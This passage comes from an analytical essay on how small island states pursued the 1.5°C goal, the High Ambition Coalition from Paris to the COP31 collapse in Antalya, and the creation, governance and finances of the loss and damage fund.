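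The islands had asked for a limit well below 1.5°C, a firm commitment to it and a pathway of cuts. The agreement included 1.5°C, but in weaker wording than they wanted and without a pathway. Ourbak and Magnan count "the inclusion of the below +1.5 °C target" among the alliance's successes, which overstates what the text gave the islands. They also quote Fry, who thought the agreement as a whole "a good outcome, albeit not a great one" for AOSIS. The islands did secure an invitation for the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C, so that the next round of talks would have better evidence.

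### Why large emitters accepted it

The islands asked for much the same thing in Copenhagen and in Paris, so comparing the two conferences helps show why their outcomes differed.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries backing 1.5°C | More than 100, on a loose count | 106 |
| Evidence | Very little on 1.5°C | Still limited on 1.5°C, but an official report had rejected 2°C as a safe limit |
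| Standing of the demand | A proposal from some states | A question that the COP had promised to consider |
| The presidency | Suspended the session when Tuvalu pressed its proposal | Mentioned 1.5°C in its opening remarks |
| What a global goal meant for each country | Unclear, since many states still wanted binding national targets | Little, since each country would set its own contribution |

Lisa Benjamin and Adelle Thomas, then both at the University of the Bahamas, put the islands' persistence first among their explanations. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas 2016), written the month after the conference, describes a long struggle led by AOSIS, without which there would have been no review and perhaps no mention of 1.5°C in the draft. If the count from Copenhagen is roughly right, the islands had found nearly all their allies within a year or so of making the demand, and then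 had a majority for six years without getting what they wanted, so they did not win by steadily adding supporters.

Benjamin and Thomas also argue that the goal resulted mainly from the Structured Expert Dialogue. Fischlin, who helped to run it, similarly writes that its report served as a basis for the negotiations in Paris. But the review ended without a recommendation, and the facilitators had not endorsed 1.5°C. They had suggested a "buffer zone" that would keep warming "well below 2 °C", a phrase that also appears in Article 2.1(a). Other people were using similar language, so the match does not prove that the dialogue influenced the text. The dialogue probably did more for the article's "well below 2 °C" limit than for its 1.5°C goal.

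*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) instead traces the number to a political push within the climate talks, which the IPCC endorsed afterwards by writing its special report. The dispute in Yokohama fits this account, because St Lucia wanted 1.5°C on the chart before there was much research behind it. Benjamin and Thomas could still be right in a narrower sense. Whatever the experts concluded, the dialogue kept 1.5°C on the official agenda for two years and made it hard to keep describing 2°C as safe.

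The effect of French chairing is harder to judge. France had supported St Lucia's request in Yokohama, so Fabius's opening remark was probably more than politeness. *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, by Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues, collects accounts from 11 sets of insiders, including negotiators for China, the United States and the small islands. It concludes that governments would very probably not have reached an agreement in 2015 without a chair to mediate between them, or without norms that deterred governments from blocking one. This conclusion concerns the agreement as a whole, and a skilled chair could have delivered one with only 2°C in it.

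Participants often give most credit to whatever they worked on themselves, and Jepsen and colleagues warn that people who were in the same room can describe what happened there differently. Ourbak's account is more interesting for this reason, because he handled relations with low-lying countries for the French presidency but gives the islands most of the credit. He and Magnan point to the islands' communication strategy and their alliances with African and Asian countries. But some of this rests on his own observation, and neither the insiders nor later scholars can show what would have happened without one of these factors.

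The sceptical explanation is that large emitters accepted the islands' 1.5°C goal because it bound them to nothing specific. Jepsen and colleagues describe how governments had settled before Paris on an agreement that would cover every country and let each decide its own contribution. A temperature goal therefore no longer determined any country's target. The contributions that governments had already submitted pointed to warming of about 3°C, according to AOSIS's chairman at the time, and adopting 1.5°C did not oblige any government to withdraw them. This explains the goal's weak verb better than any other account does.

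The freedom to set their own non-binding pledges doesn't explain well why large emitters accepted the 1.5°C goal in Paris and not earlier. The Copenhagen Accord was also non-binding and let countries choose their own pledges, so large emitters could have made the same gesture in 2009. One reply is that they still expected a binding treaty to follow and did not want 1.5°C in it. But the review clause, the experts' verdict on 2°C and a sympathetic presidency had all come since then, and they made refusal more awkward.

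Some governments saw risks in the 1.5°C goal. Saudi Arabia put so much effort into obstructing the review that it probably thought the outcome mattered, although it may partly have been saving a concession to trade later. An oil exporter has reason to dislike a goal that implies an earlier end to fossil fuels, even when no article requires one. Rich countries could worry that once the world passed an agreed limit, victims would cite it in claims for compensation. The decision adopted alongside the agreement excluded liability for loss and damage.

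Large emitters seem to have been able to agree to the 1.5°C clause because it required little of them, and they agreed only as far as that remained true. The clause was there to agree to because of the islands' work. Their alliance, AOSIS, had been demanding one since 2008. The High Ambition Coalition, which included the EU and the United States by the closing days in Paris, also asked for one.

### What needed a forum open to every state

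The EU chose 2°C for itself, and the small group in Copenhagen wrote it into the accord. The islands had little power to attach conditions in either case. They got their review when governments wanted to make 2°C the goal of a treaty the islands belonged to. A club of large economies could have adopted 2°C without a review clause, and Tuvalu could not have interrupted the meeting because it would not have been a member.

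The expert dialogue depended on the open forum too. Governments get scientific advice in many places, but a panel convened by the largest emitters would have had no particular reason to take up Singapore's questions. The majority of 106 carried weight only in a body where each state counts once, and even there it did not decide the matter. The COP's invitation to the IPCC led to a report with a summary that governments approve line by line, which the islands could not have produced by paying for their own research on 1.5°C.

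But Saudi Arabia also had a seat in the same forum and used it to stop the review from recommending anything. Its objection blocked the goal until the French presidency moved discussion of it from the open committee to consultations among ministers.

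## What the High Ambition Coalition added, from Paris to Antalya

Some ministers had been meeting privately for months before the French presidency gave them the hardest questions in Paris. On 9 December 2015, three days before the conference ended, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, presented them to the press as a coalition of more than 100 countries. King (2015), who covered the launch for Climate Home, writes that the podium needed extra chairs to fit envoys from the United States, the EU, Germany and the Gambia. The islands already had the power to object and a majority behind 1.5°C, and the coalition gave them large emitters as public allies.

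### How the coalition formed

Yamin (2021), who advised the Marshall Islands, traces the idea for the coalition to the failure in Copenhagen in *The High Ambition Coalition*. Yamin argues that governments wanting a strong agreement in 2009 were "stuck in silos within their own coalitions". Island states negotiated as part of the G77 and European states as part of the EU, so two governments with similar aims might hardly speak to each other. After Copenhagen they began to meet in informal settings such as the Cartagena Dialogue, where rich and poor states could compare positions without committing their negotiating groups.

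In *EU Climate Commissioner*, Arias Cañete, who held that post at the time, dates the coalition's own first meeting to 17 May 2015 in Berlin. He chaired it with Norway's minister, and 12 other governments attended, including Germany, the UK, Mexico, Angola, Grenada and the Marshall Islands. They wanted a long-term goal, reviews every five years, common rules for reporting and a fair deal on finance. The group met again on the margins of other climate meetings in Luxembourg, New York and Paris, and its ministers recruited in between. Arias Cañete went to Papua New Guinea, Morocco, Ecuador and Brazil, while de Brum visited Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. By November, according to Arias Cañete, the ministers attending represented more than 80 countries.

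On Sunday 6 December, midway through the Paris conference, members of the group met for dinner at a restaurant near the Louvre. King lists the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, St Lucia, Grenada, Angola, Norway, Mexico, Colombia, the EU and the United States among the guests. They agreed the talks were heading for a weak deal. The next day the US climate envoy, Todd Stern, told reporters about a "high-ambition coalition". The Inquirer's *What’s behind movement for ‘high ambition’ in Paris?* credits him with the name.

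On 8 December the EU announced that it had agreed on the core elements of a deal with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said on 9 December that his country was joining too, and promised to double US grants for adaptation, then $400 million a year, by 2020. Hours before the launch, the EU was still pressing Stern to accept tougher legal language as a condition of joining. Canada, Japan and Australia joined next, and Brazil joined in the last days of the conference.

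De Brum named four positions that members could support: recognition of the "below 1.5-degree" goal, a clear pathway to a low-carbon future, updates every five years, and a strong support package for developing countries, including $100 billion a year. Anyone who wanted to join had to ask de Brum in person. Dean Bialek, a negotiator for the Marshall Islands, told King that the delegation accepted no emails and that ministers had to come to its office and shake hands. This was partly for show, but ministers probably find it harder to back out of a promise made face to face than one made by signing a joint letter.

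### Rival claims to authorship

King could not establish whose idea the coalition was. Three of the participants gave different accounts of it soon afterwards.

| Claimant | Their part, by their own account | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | De Brum sounded out governments from July 2015 and convened the group | 1.5°C, and emission cuts by China and India as well as by rich states |
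| EU | Arias Cañete co-chaired the first meeting in May and called the coalition the "masterplan of Europe and its allies" | Five-year reviews, common reporting rules and a place at the centre of the talks |
| United States | Stern brought in the largest economy, which he called "rocket fuel" for the group | Emerging economies taking on more of the burden |

These claims are mostly compatible. Arias Cañete was speaking to Europeans and told them to be proud of Europe, but he also called de Brum the group's "proud leader". *US joins 'ambition coalition' at UN climate talks* (Clark, 2015) cites Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, as saying that the group began informally in July, which fits the Marshallese account. If the Berlin meeting went as Arias Cañete describes, the Marshall Islands was one of a dozen guests in May and had become the leader by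 the time the group went public.

The United States has the weakest claim to have built the coalition. In a Reuters interview, reposted as *For U.S. Climate Envoy, New Coalition Helped Turn Tide in Paris* (2015), Stern said he decided to join after a bad round of talks in Bonn about a month before Paris. The Inquirer reports that at least two negotiators thought the United States had manoeuvred itself into the discussions and then taken the lead by naming the group. Stern may still be right about "rocket fuel", because a country that large can matter more than the founders even if it joins late.

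The allies did not want the same things. Arias Cañete set out Europe's demands and successes at length without mentioning 1.5°C. Clark reported at the time that the United States seemed happy to leave the main goal at 2°C, although it would accept a mention of 1.5°C. The Reuters interview, published after the conference, describes 1.5°C as a goal the whole alliance shared. Clark's account is probably more reliable because it dates from before anyone knew how the talks would end.

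### Why the objectors became isolated

For two decades the talks had classed countries as rich or poor by their status in 1992. A large developing country could oppose a demand as a member of the G77, which made the dispute look like one between rich and poor. This was very bad for the Marshall Islands, King explains, because its atolls could not survive if China and India kept increasing their emissions, but pressing the two countries meant breaking ranks with its own negotiating group.

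The coalition made it harder for China and India, which opposed five-yearly reviews and stricter reporting, to say they were defending the poor, because many of the poorest states were asking for both. Arias Cañete described the new division between countries as "the willing versus the unwilling". A COP president can overrule a lone objector more easily than a group, so a government that expects to be alone has a reason to settle.

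Brazil's entry weakened the objectors most. Brazil belonged to BASIC, an alliance with South Africa, India and China that other delegations regarded as hardline. Unlike most developing countries, it had set an absolute limit on emissions across its whole economy, so it had less to fear from strict reviews than its partners did. Bialek said Brazil's decision gave the French room to keep pushing for a tough deal. The French presidency received constant informal briefings on the coalition's strength, so it had some idea of who would resist when several developing countries tried to remove the more ambitious parts of the text on Friday 11 December.

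Each ally gained something from the coalition. The islands got pressure on China and India that they could not have applied alone. The EU, which had been left out of the key talks in Copenhagen and had played a minor role in Lima in 2014, got the five-year reviews it wanted and much of the credit. The United States got an agreement that placed more responsibility on emerging economies.

It is harder to credit the coalition with the 1.5°C goal. Bialek said it was "instrumental in opening some developed countries up to the idea". But the Inquirer reports that about 112 countries, including France and Germany, had backed 1.5°C by the end of the conference's first week, before the coalition launched. The coalition's most plausible contribution to the goal is getting the United States to tolerate it. It probably made more difference to the five-year reviews, since China and India were openly resisting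 them and Brazil's move left those two countries with fewer allies.

### A hundred countries or a press event

Critics replied that the coalition was mostly a press event. De Brum said at the launch that "this is not a negotiating group". Unlike AOSIS or the G77, it submitted no joint position, and many of its members still belonged to the G77 alongside China and India. Ian Fry, Tuvalu's negotiator, had been at the dinner on 6 December, but by the following Saturday he was telling King that the coalition was "a self proclaimed group" and that Tuvalu was not part of it.

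The figure of 100 countries may overstate the coalition's support. The High Ambition Coalition's own history refers to more than 30 ministers "representing groupings made up of about 100 countries". The 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, the EU's 28 members at the time and the United States add up to 108. That total counts every government in a bloc, whether or not it agreed with de Brum's list, and includes South Africa, one of the four members of BASIC.

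The critics were right about what the number meant, but that did not make the coalition useless. A COP takes no votes, so the exact count mattered less than whether China and India expected to be isolated. Michael Jacobs, a former adviser to the British prime minister Gordon Brown, thought the coalition was a calculated move that gave France just enough support to get a decent deal through. Saleemul Huq, who worked with the LDCs, said afterwards that the vulnerable countries had organised and won over others, and that "in the end they got everyone". Both men sympathised with the coalition's aims, and China and India have not said whether the coalition changed their minds.

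An alliance held together by personal promises may not last. De Brum had lost his seat in parliament the week before the launch. Two days after the conference, Arias Cañete insisted that the EU would not consider changing its climate goals until 2020. Yamin, who regards the coalition as a device for one occasion, blames its demise after Paris on the failure of the EU and others to deliver and on the election of Donald Trump.

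The Marshall Islands nevertheless kept the name in use and still convenes the group, with support from Independent Diplomat. The coalition says that 50 countries supported its statement at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, and that it strongly influenced later decisions on coal and finance. At the start of COP31, 22 ministers signed the High Ambition Coalition's *COP31 Must Respond to Overshoot* (2026). Half of them were European and seven came from AOSIS members, but neither the United States nor Brazil signed. The fall from 100 to 22 exaggerates the decline, because the earlier figure was based on blocs and the later one on signatures, but the coalition was certainly weaker without the United States and Brazil.

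### The collapse in Antalya

The dispute at COP31 was over words that governments had already accepted. At COP28 in 2023 they agreed to "transition away from fossil fuels". At COP30 in Belém, scores of countries wanted a plan for that transition but accepted the Brazilian presidency's offer to write a roadmap outside the formal talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*. In Antalya, the COP31 presidency's first draft of the cover decision mentioned Brazil's roadmap. Russia and the Arab Group rejected the draft, according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP we need*, a blog that follows the negotiations closely and takes the islands' side.

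The talks were already a day late when coalition members made their main attempt to change the text. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Germany, small islands and others sent the presidency a proposal backed by about 130 countries. It would have named the transition away from fossil fuels in the decision and dropped a reference to capturing carbon from industry and power plants. Delegates told Reuters that Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials visited the presidency's offices repeatedly that night, while other groups struggled to get a meeting. "It seems like we are negotiating with the Saudis," said Maina Talia, Tuvalu's climate minister.

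The final draft recalled the Dubai agreement without repeating its words on fossil fuels. It kept an aspiration to capture carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035. Turkey and Australia also offered support for electrification with the greatest possible use of clean energy, which seemed to satisfy Saudi Arabia, according to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026). Darragh O'Brien of Ireland, who spoke for the EU, said the Europeans in the end asked only for an acknowledgement that some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels, and that the presidency refused this too.

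At the closing session on 22 November, Belize and Norway joined the EU, the UK, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu in rejecting the text. Fletcher (2026), in *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say ‘Fossil Fuels’*, also lists Tuvalu. Forty-four hours after the conference should have ended, Murat Kurum, its Turkish president, declared that there was no agreement. In Reuters' *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse* (2026), Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, said they were deadlocked because some parties insisted on mentioning the transition and others threatened to veto any text that did.

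The loss was smaller than some headlines implied. Presidencies have regularly used cover decisions only since 2021, and Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, points out that governments negotiate them hurriedly and set up no monitoring for them. The COP also adopted several decisions on its formal agenda, though most were procedural or weak. In Pardikar's view, the two presidencies had risked the whole conference on a text they did not need.

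### Two accounts of who was to blame

Carbon Brief reported that the objectors had rejected a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance, and that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, attributed the collapse largely to "high-stakes brinkmanship" by the EU, which they said had threatened to walk out. The two accounts agree on who objected and on how little the COP offered in finance, but differ on which side caused the failure.

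Bowen's explanation suggests that neither side could have caused the deadlock alone. Saudi Arabia and its allies would have blocked a text with the words, and the EU and its allies blocked one without them. Chatterjee and Kung treat leaving the words out as the neutral course, because Brazil's roadmap was voluntary and had never had everyone's agreement. This is a reasonable objection to the roadmap, but a weaker one to the Dubai wording, which every government had let through three years before, or to the very mild sentence that O'Brien says the EU wanted at the end.

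Some of the most striking details in the Third World Network account come only from unnamed sources, including the allegation that European ministers used a "threatening tone" with a developing country to win its support. The same sources say that AOSIS and the LDCs each had members on both sides. Some went to the presidency with the EU, under the High Ambition Coalition's name, to say that they would reject a text without the roadmap. Others then went with the Arab Group and India's allies to warn against including anything that lacked consensus.

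Public statements support the claim of a split. Pardikar reports that Ghana, speaking for the African Group, was willing to accept the final text despite its weakness on finance. The African Group includes most of the LDCs and several AOSIS members. Ministers from two of its countries, Sierra Leone and Seychelles, had signed the coalition's statement two weeks earlier. Nepal, an LDC, told the closing session that it would not be good to go home without a decision.

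The head counts are much less reliable. Chatterjee and Kung say the supposed 130 supporters did not exist, because the groups that rejected the roadmap contain more than 100 developing countries. The two figures add up to over 230, but the climate treaty has only 198 parties. Some governments may have wanted the Dubai wording but not the roadmap, which would put them on both lists. Both sides also probably counted whole blocs whose members disagreed, as the coalition had done in Paris.

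European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says a small group blocked the fossil fuel language and a "bigger majority" refused to accept a text without it. The record of the closing session does not show a majority. The EU's 27 members and the seven other objectors named in these reports total 34 states, fewer than the African Group alone.

This is roughly the reverse of what happened in Paris. In 2015 the coalition drew away enough of the G77 to leave a few large countries looking isolated. In Antalya most developing countries that spoke through their groups were ready to accept the text, and the coalition's members objected. Chatterjee and Kung even list Grupo Sur, a South American group that includes Brazil, among those that did not support putting Brazil's own roadmap in the decision.

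### The stalled reform of decision-making

Some coalition members had expected this and tried to change how the COP decides. When the conference opened on 9 November, the COP held the proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to allow voting "in abeyance", so it stayed on the agenda without discussion. Three days later Tuvalu asked for a working group to study the options for voting. Monaco supported the request, but the Arab Group opposed it and said consensus was the only way forward. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes this exchange from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, along with a proposal from the Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Mexico, to adopt the long-disputed voting rule.

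The EU took a milder position than Tuvalu and was ready to accept the presidency's procedural proposal as long as parties could reopen the discussion at any time. Donors have long worried about losing votes on finance, which probably limits how much support the islands can expect from their European partners.

The first draft of the Antalya pact offered consultations led by three successive COP presidencies and a dialogue in June 2027, but it described the process as "consensus based". *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes a letter in which Panama demanded a way to decide by simple majority when consensus fails, and said it would object to any decision that left the current rules unchanged. Parties adopted no version of the pact. They also failed to agree on the separate agenda item about decision-making, which moves automatically to the next session under the COP's draft rules.

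A vote in Antalya would at least have tested the competing head counts. If 130 governments really supported the fossil fuel wording, it would have passed under Panama's simple majority rule but fallen just short of two-thirds of all parties. If more than 100 opposed it, it would have failed under either rule.

On 3 December the UN climate secretariat announced changes that it could make without the parties' agreement. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports that the secretariat will advise presidencies more closely on their priorities and negotiating strategy, conduct diplomacy throughout the year and try to connect each summit's work to the last. These changes might prevent a presidency from misjudging the parties as badly as Turkey and Australia did. They keep the requirement for consensus, although the UN's climate chief, Simon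 Stiell, said the secretariat would support requests for "further evolution of the process".

### What the alliance costs its poorer members

The coalition had more leverage in Paris than in Antalya. The French presidency wanted an ambitious text and could use the coalition's apparent size to argue for one. China and India also had reasons to want an agreement in 2015. Bowen, by contrast, described his job as steering towards "the most ambitious outcome that consensus will allow", which gave the firmest objector much influence over the draft. In Antalya, Saudi Arabia could accept either the final draft or no draft at all, since neither would have named fossil fuels. The coalition's threat to walk away therefore gave it little reason to change its position.

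Belonging to such an alliance affects what a poor state can ask for. De Brum's four positions in 2015 did not mention loss and damage, although he and Stern had fought over it three years earlier. They did include the $100 billion a year that rich countries had already promised in Copenhagen. The islands may have judged correctly that the United States would not join a coalition that asked for compensation, but they still had to pursue that claim through AOSIS and the G77.

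Finance was also disputed in Antalya. Eleven European ministers signed the coalition's statement, which calls climate finance "woefully inadequate". According to Pardikar, the EU then obstructed several of the negotiations on finance, and the UK, Canada and Japan largely took its side. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, the Marshall Islands' lead negotiator, told the closing session that "our partners showed up to this COP with empty hands". She told Reuters afterwards that she would sleep well for not having signed a text that promoted carbon capture.

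The poorer members also risk their standing with the G77, whose support they need in finance negotiations. One negotiator told the presidency not to assume a group's consent because a few of its members had sided with the EU. Another said that European calls to phase out fossil fuels seemed hypocritical while Europe was buying African gas. An LDC that hopes to sell gas has different interests from an atoll, so EU support for the atoll can look like pressure on the LDC.

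Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, said that developing countries had lost "lots of things" they wanted because of the collapse. How much they lost is uncertain, because the last draft had already put off decisions on adaptation finance, and Carbon Brief reported no decision on a proposed target of $120 billion. A state that needs the money soon could reasonably prefer a weak promise to none, as Nepal seemed to. The Marshall Islands judged that this text would harm it more than having no text at all.

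Some coalition members are now putting more effort into meetings where Saudi Arabia has no veto. In 2026, 57 countries attended a conference on moving away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, Colombia, and Tuvalu and Ireland will co-host the next one. India and Nigeria, both large fossil fuel producers, have expressed support for Brazil's roadmap outside the formal talks. But governments can easily leave a voluntary group. Colombia had withdrawn by the time COP31 met, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026).

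## How the loss and damage fund was won and what it pays

The High Ambition Coalition's list of demands in Paris left out loss and damage, although island states had been asking for money to cover climate harm since before the climate treaty existed. Most of the European governments that supported island states on 1.5°C opposed them on this issue because they would have to pay.

### An insurance pool for rising seas

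In December 1991, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of AOSIS. Industrialised countries would pay into the pool to compensate small island and low-lying developing countries for losses from sea level rise.

The AOSIS draft took its method for sharing the cost from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, under which governments contribute partly according to national income and partly according to the power of their reactors. The draft replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions, so half of a country's contribution would depend on its share of the contributing group's gross national product and half on its share of the group's emissions. A country with 20 percent of the group's output and 30 percent of its emissions would have paid 25 percent of the cost. Claims could begin only after the sea had risen by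 an agreed amount, so contributors would have had some years before the first payout.

Governments did not adopt the insurance pool. The 1992 treaty mentions insurance only in a list of measures to consider for vulnerable countries. Rich states had reasons to refuse the pool, even though it would have paid out nothing for years. Paying contributions based on their emissions would have meant accepting that emissions caused the harm, and a government that accepted this for sea level rise would have found it hard to reject the same formula for droughts and storms.

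### A mechanism without money and an article without liability

Governments started a work programme on loss and damage in Cancún in 2010 and agreed in Doha in 2012 to set up institutional arrangements, but they did not create the first dedicated body, the Warsaw International Mechanism, until COP19 in Warsaw in 2013. Typhoon Haiyan had just killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, and negotiators for the G77 and China had walked out of a late-night session on loss and damage. The mechanism's tasks were to improve knowledge of the problem, coordinate the organisations working on it, and enhance "action and support, including finance, technology and capacity-building". Nobody provided significant money. LDYC's *Loss and Damage Framework Model Decisions Review* (2026), from a coalition of young campaigners, describes how the mechanism turned to non-financial support as a result.

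In Paris two years later, loss and damage was one of AOSIS's three red lines for an agreement, according to Ourbak and Magnan. The islands wanted an article on it separate from adaptation, so that rich states could not say that their money for seawalls already covered the problem. The islands got Article 8. The United States and other rich countries had a red line too, and got paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, which states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

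This exclusion limits only what a state can claim under Article 8 and leaves open what one state may owe another under general international law. Several Pacific states declared when they joined the agreement that they were not giving up their rights under that law, and courts have since dealt with responsibility on other legal grounds. Within the climate talks, though, the paragraph ended any prospect of a scheme like the 1991 one, in which emitters would pay because they had emitted. Ourbak and Magnan still call the article a clear success for AOSIS, though one reduced by the exclusion and the lack of a clear source of funds.

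### Refusal in Glasgow, agreement in Sharm el-Sheikh

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the G77 and China asked for a facility to finance loss and damage. The United States and the EU refused, and the islands had to settle for the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions that would run until 2024 with no promise of a decision. A year later, at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, the United States and the EU agreed to create a fund.

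Part of the explanation is procedural. Delegates can adopt decisions only on subjects on the agenda, and the Glasgow facility had no agenda item of its own. In 2022 Pakistan, then chair of the G77, requested an item on funding arrangements for loss and damage. A COP adopts its agenda by consensus, so rich countries could have blocked the item, but developing countries could have delayed the opening of the conference in response. After long consultations just before the opening session, negotiators agreed to add the item with the understanding that the talks would not involve liability or compensation.

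Pakistan was also that year's most visible victim of extreme weather. Floods there killed more than 1,700 people and caused $30 billion in damage and losses, according to the Lowy Institute's *Nepal’s floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work*. Grants fell far short of the cost, and the government borrowed billions more, including $400 million to rebuild homes and infrastructure. Pakistan produces less than 1 percent of the world's emissions. Its negotiators could point to villages still under water when the conference began, whereas an atoll's losses lie partly in the future.

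The G77 wanted a new fund, while the EU had argued for using existing institutions. Late on the second Thursday of the conference, the EU's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to accept a new fund if a wider group of countries contributed, which in practice meant China, and if the money went to the most vulnerable. He also asked for stronger commitments to cut emissions, including a global peak by 2025. The offer could have divided the G77, because China might have had to pay and middle-income countries might have lost access, but the group stayed united. The United States, by then almost alone in opposing the fund, gave way two days later.

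The EU got rather little for its offer. The decision directs the fund to "particularly vulnerable" developing countries without defining them, and it invites money from many sources but obliges no one to pay. The conference's cover decision omitted the 2025 peak. However, one of Timmermans's warnings, that setting up and filling a new fund would take years, has held up well.

By 2022 the demand had also become much cheaper to accept, because it no longer included the 1991 proposal's formula, compulsory contributions or link to emissions. This supports the sceptical view that capability holders make concessions when they have little to lose. But a voluntary fund would have been just as cheap in Glasgow, and the same governments refused one there. Between the two conferences, developing countries got the issue onto the agenda, and the floods made it embarrassing to offer Pakistan another dialogue.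 The EU's move then left the United States isolated. The islands had kept the claim going for three decades, but Pakistan, a much larger developing country, did a good deal to get it accepted.

### Who controls the fund

Twenty-four negotiators spent most of 2023 working out the fund's rules, and COP28 in Dubai adopted the result on its first day. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the talks, and Germany each pledged $100 million that afternoon. The Emirates count as a developing country in the climate talks, so their pledge gave the EU a small part of the wider donor base it had wanted.

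The fund's governing instrument, its founding rules, creates a board of 26 members. Developed countries have 12 seats and developing countries have 14, including two for small island developing states and two for the LDCs. The board decides by consensus where it can. Unlike the COP, it can vote when consensus fails, and a decision then needs four-fifths of those present. With all members present, 21 votes pass a decision and six block it. The four seats for small islands and LDCs are too few to block a decision alone, but any six of the 12 developed-country members can. Islanders also hold some of the regional seats. The speakers at the July 2026 meeting included people from at least five AOSIS countries, among them a co-chair from the Dominican Republic.

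The hardest question in 2023 was who should host the fund. Rich states, led by the United States, wanted the World Bank to do it. Many developing countries distrusted the bank because its shareholders vote roughly in proportion to their capital, and the United States is the largest shareholder. They eventually accepted the bank as host of the fund's secretariat and trustee of its money for an interim four years (Climate Funds Update, 2026). They also attached 11 conditions, including direct access to the fund for every developing country (LDYC, 2026). COP33 will decide in 2028 whether the arrangement becomes permanent (Climate Funds Update, *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*).

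The World Bank's role as trustee has already delayed some of the fund's work. The trustee agreement requires recipients to have safeguards "functionally equivalent" to those of the development banks, and the World Bank must accept the process for judging this. In July 2026 this requirement stalled a programme to help poor countries prepare their applications. Richard Sherman, South Africa's board member, proposed that the co-chairs sign the funding agreements, which would have avoided the test, but European members wanted the bank to sign. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that Sherman warned the board was "at a crisis point" and that the co-chair then suspended the item. Hong writes for Third World Network, which favours the developing countries' side, but the quotations come from an open session. The dispute suggests that seats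 on the board give the islands less control than they appear to, because a trustee with its own standards can delay what the board has approved.

The first grants are to come through a start-up phase, the Barbados Implementation Modalities, which the board agreed in Barbados in April 2025. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that members from rich countries cut the phase's budget from about $300 million to $250 million. The talks nearly failed, and in Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund’s first year and what comes next*, one board member recalls threatening to lock colleagues in the room until they decided.

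e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase* reports that each grant is worth between $5 million and $20 million, and that activists had wanted more of the money to go directly to communities. The board reserved at least half of the start-up budget for small islands and LDCs. This favors them over other developing countries, but $125 million shared among more than 70 states is less than $2 million each. In April 2026 the board agreed to let governments receive grants directly into their national budgets, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. That should help small administrations that cannot easily manage a separate project for every donor.

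### Pledges, payments and requests

Governments have pledged much more than they have paid, and developing countries have asked for several times the amount pledged. The most detailed figures are in *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), which reports the trustee's accounts for July.

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $822 million | September 2026 |
| Pledged, with no signed agreement | $196.6 million | 7 July 2026 |
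| Signed but not yet paid | $128.3 million | 7 July 2026 |
| Available to the fund | $474 million | 7 July 2026 |
| Set aside for start-up grants | $342 million | After the July board meeting |
| Requested | $2.8 billion | End of June 2026 |
| Provisionally set aside for Nepal | $21.6 million | 22 October 2026 |

About two-fifths of the pledged money has therefore not arrived, nearly three years after most governments promised it. Signed contributions are expected to bring in about $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. The $474 million includes about $27 million in promissory notes. France's board member regarded these as equivalent to cash, but Sherman disagreed and alluded to the UK's decision earlier in 2026 to halve its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, a much larger UN fund for emission cuts and adaptation.

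In July the board added $92 million to the original $250 million for grants and set aside $8 million for fees. Palmuu writes that this would leave "less than a million" for new decisions, but the article's figures leave about $96 million, so Palmuu probably meant less than a hundred million. The money for Nepal reduces that to about $75 million, before any later payments. According to Geographical, the fund warned in April that it could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

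The 176 requests came from 119 countries and averaged about $16 million. The money set aside for grants would cover roughly an eighth of the total requested, and full payment of every pledge would cover less than a third. The requests also understate the need, because each was capped at $20 million and together they could not have exceeded about $3.5 billion however bad the damage was. In 2018 the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino projected that developing countries would suffer $290 billion to $580 billion a year in damage by 2030 after adaptation. Such projections depend heavily on assumptions about growth and warming, but governments have so far pledged less than 0.3 percent of the low estimate for a single year.

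The fund has so little money that affected states compete with one another for it. By July the secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth $77.4 million before fees. The board deferred them and asked for a more varied first package, which it is due to consider on 15–18 December 2026. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda called the fund "woefully undercapitalized" and said that members were "trading off on people's lives". Lily Matus of Belize objected to making countries compete for a place in the queue.

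### Nepal's $20 million

On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice collapsed in the Himalayas and sent flash floods through parts of Nepal and Tibet. More than 1,400 people died and thousands were missing. Five days later the finance and environment ministers of Nepal, one of the LDCs, wrote to the fund. Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test* reports that on 2 September board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the LDCs formally asked for an emergency meeting.

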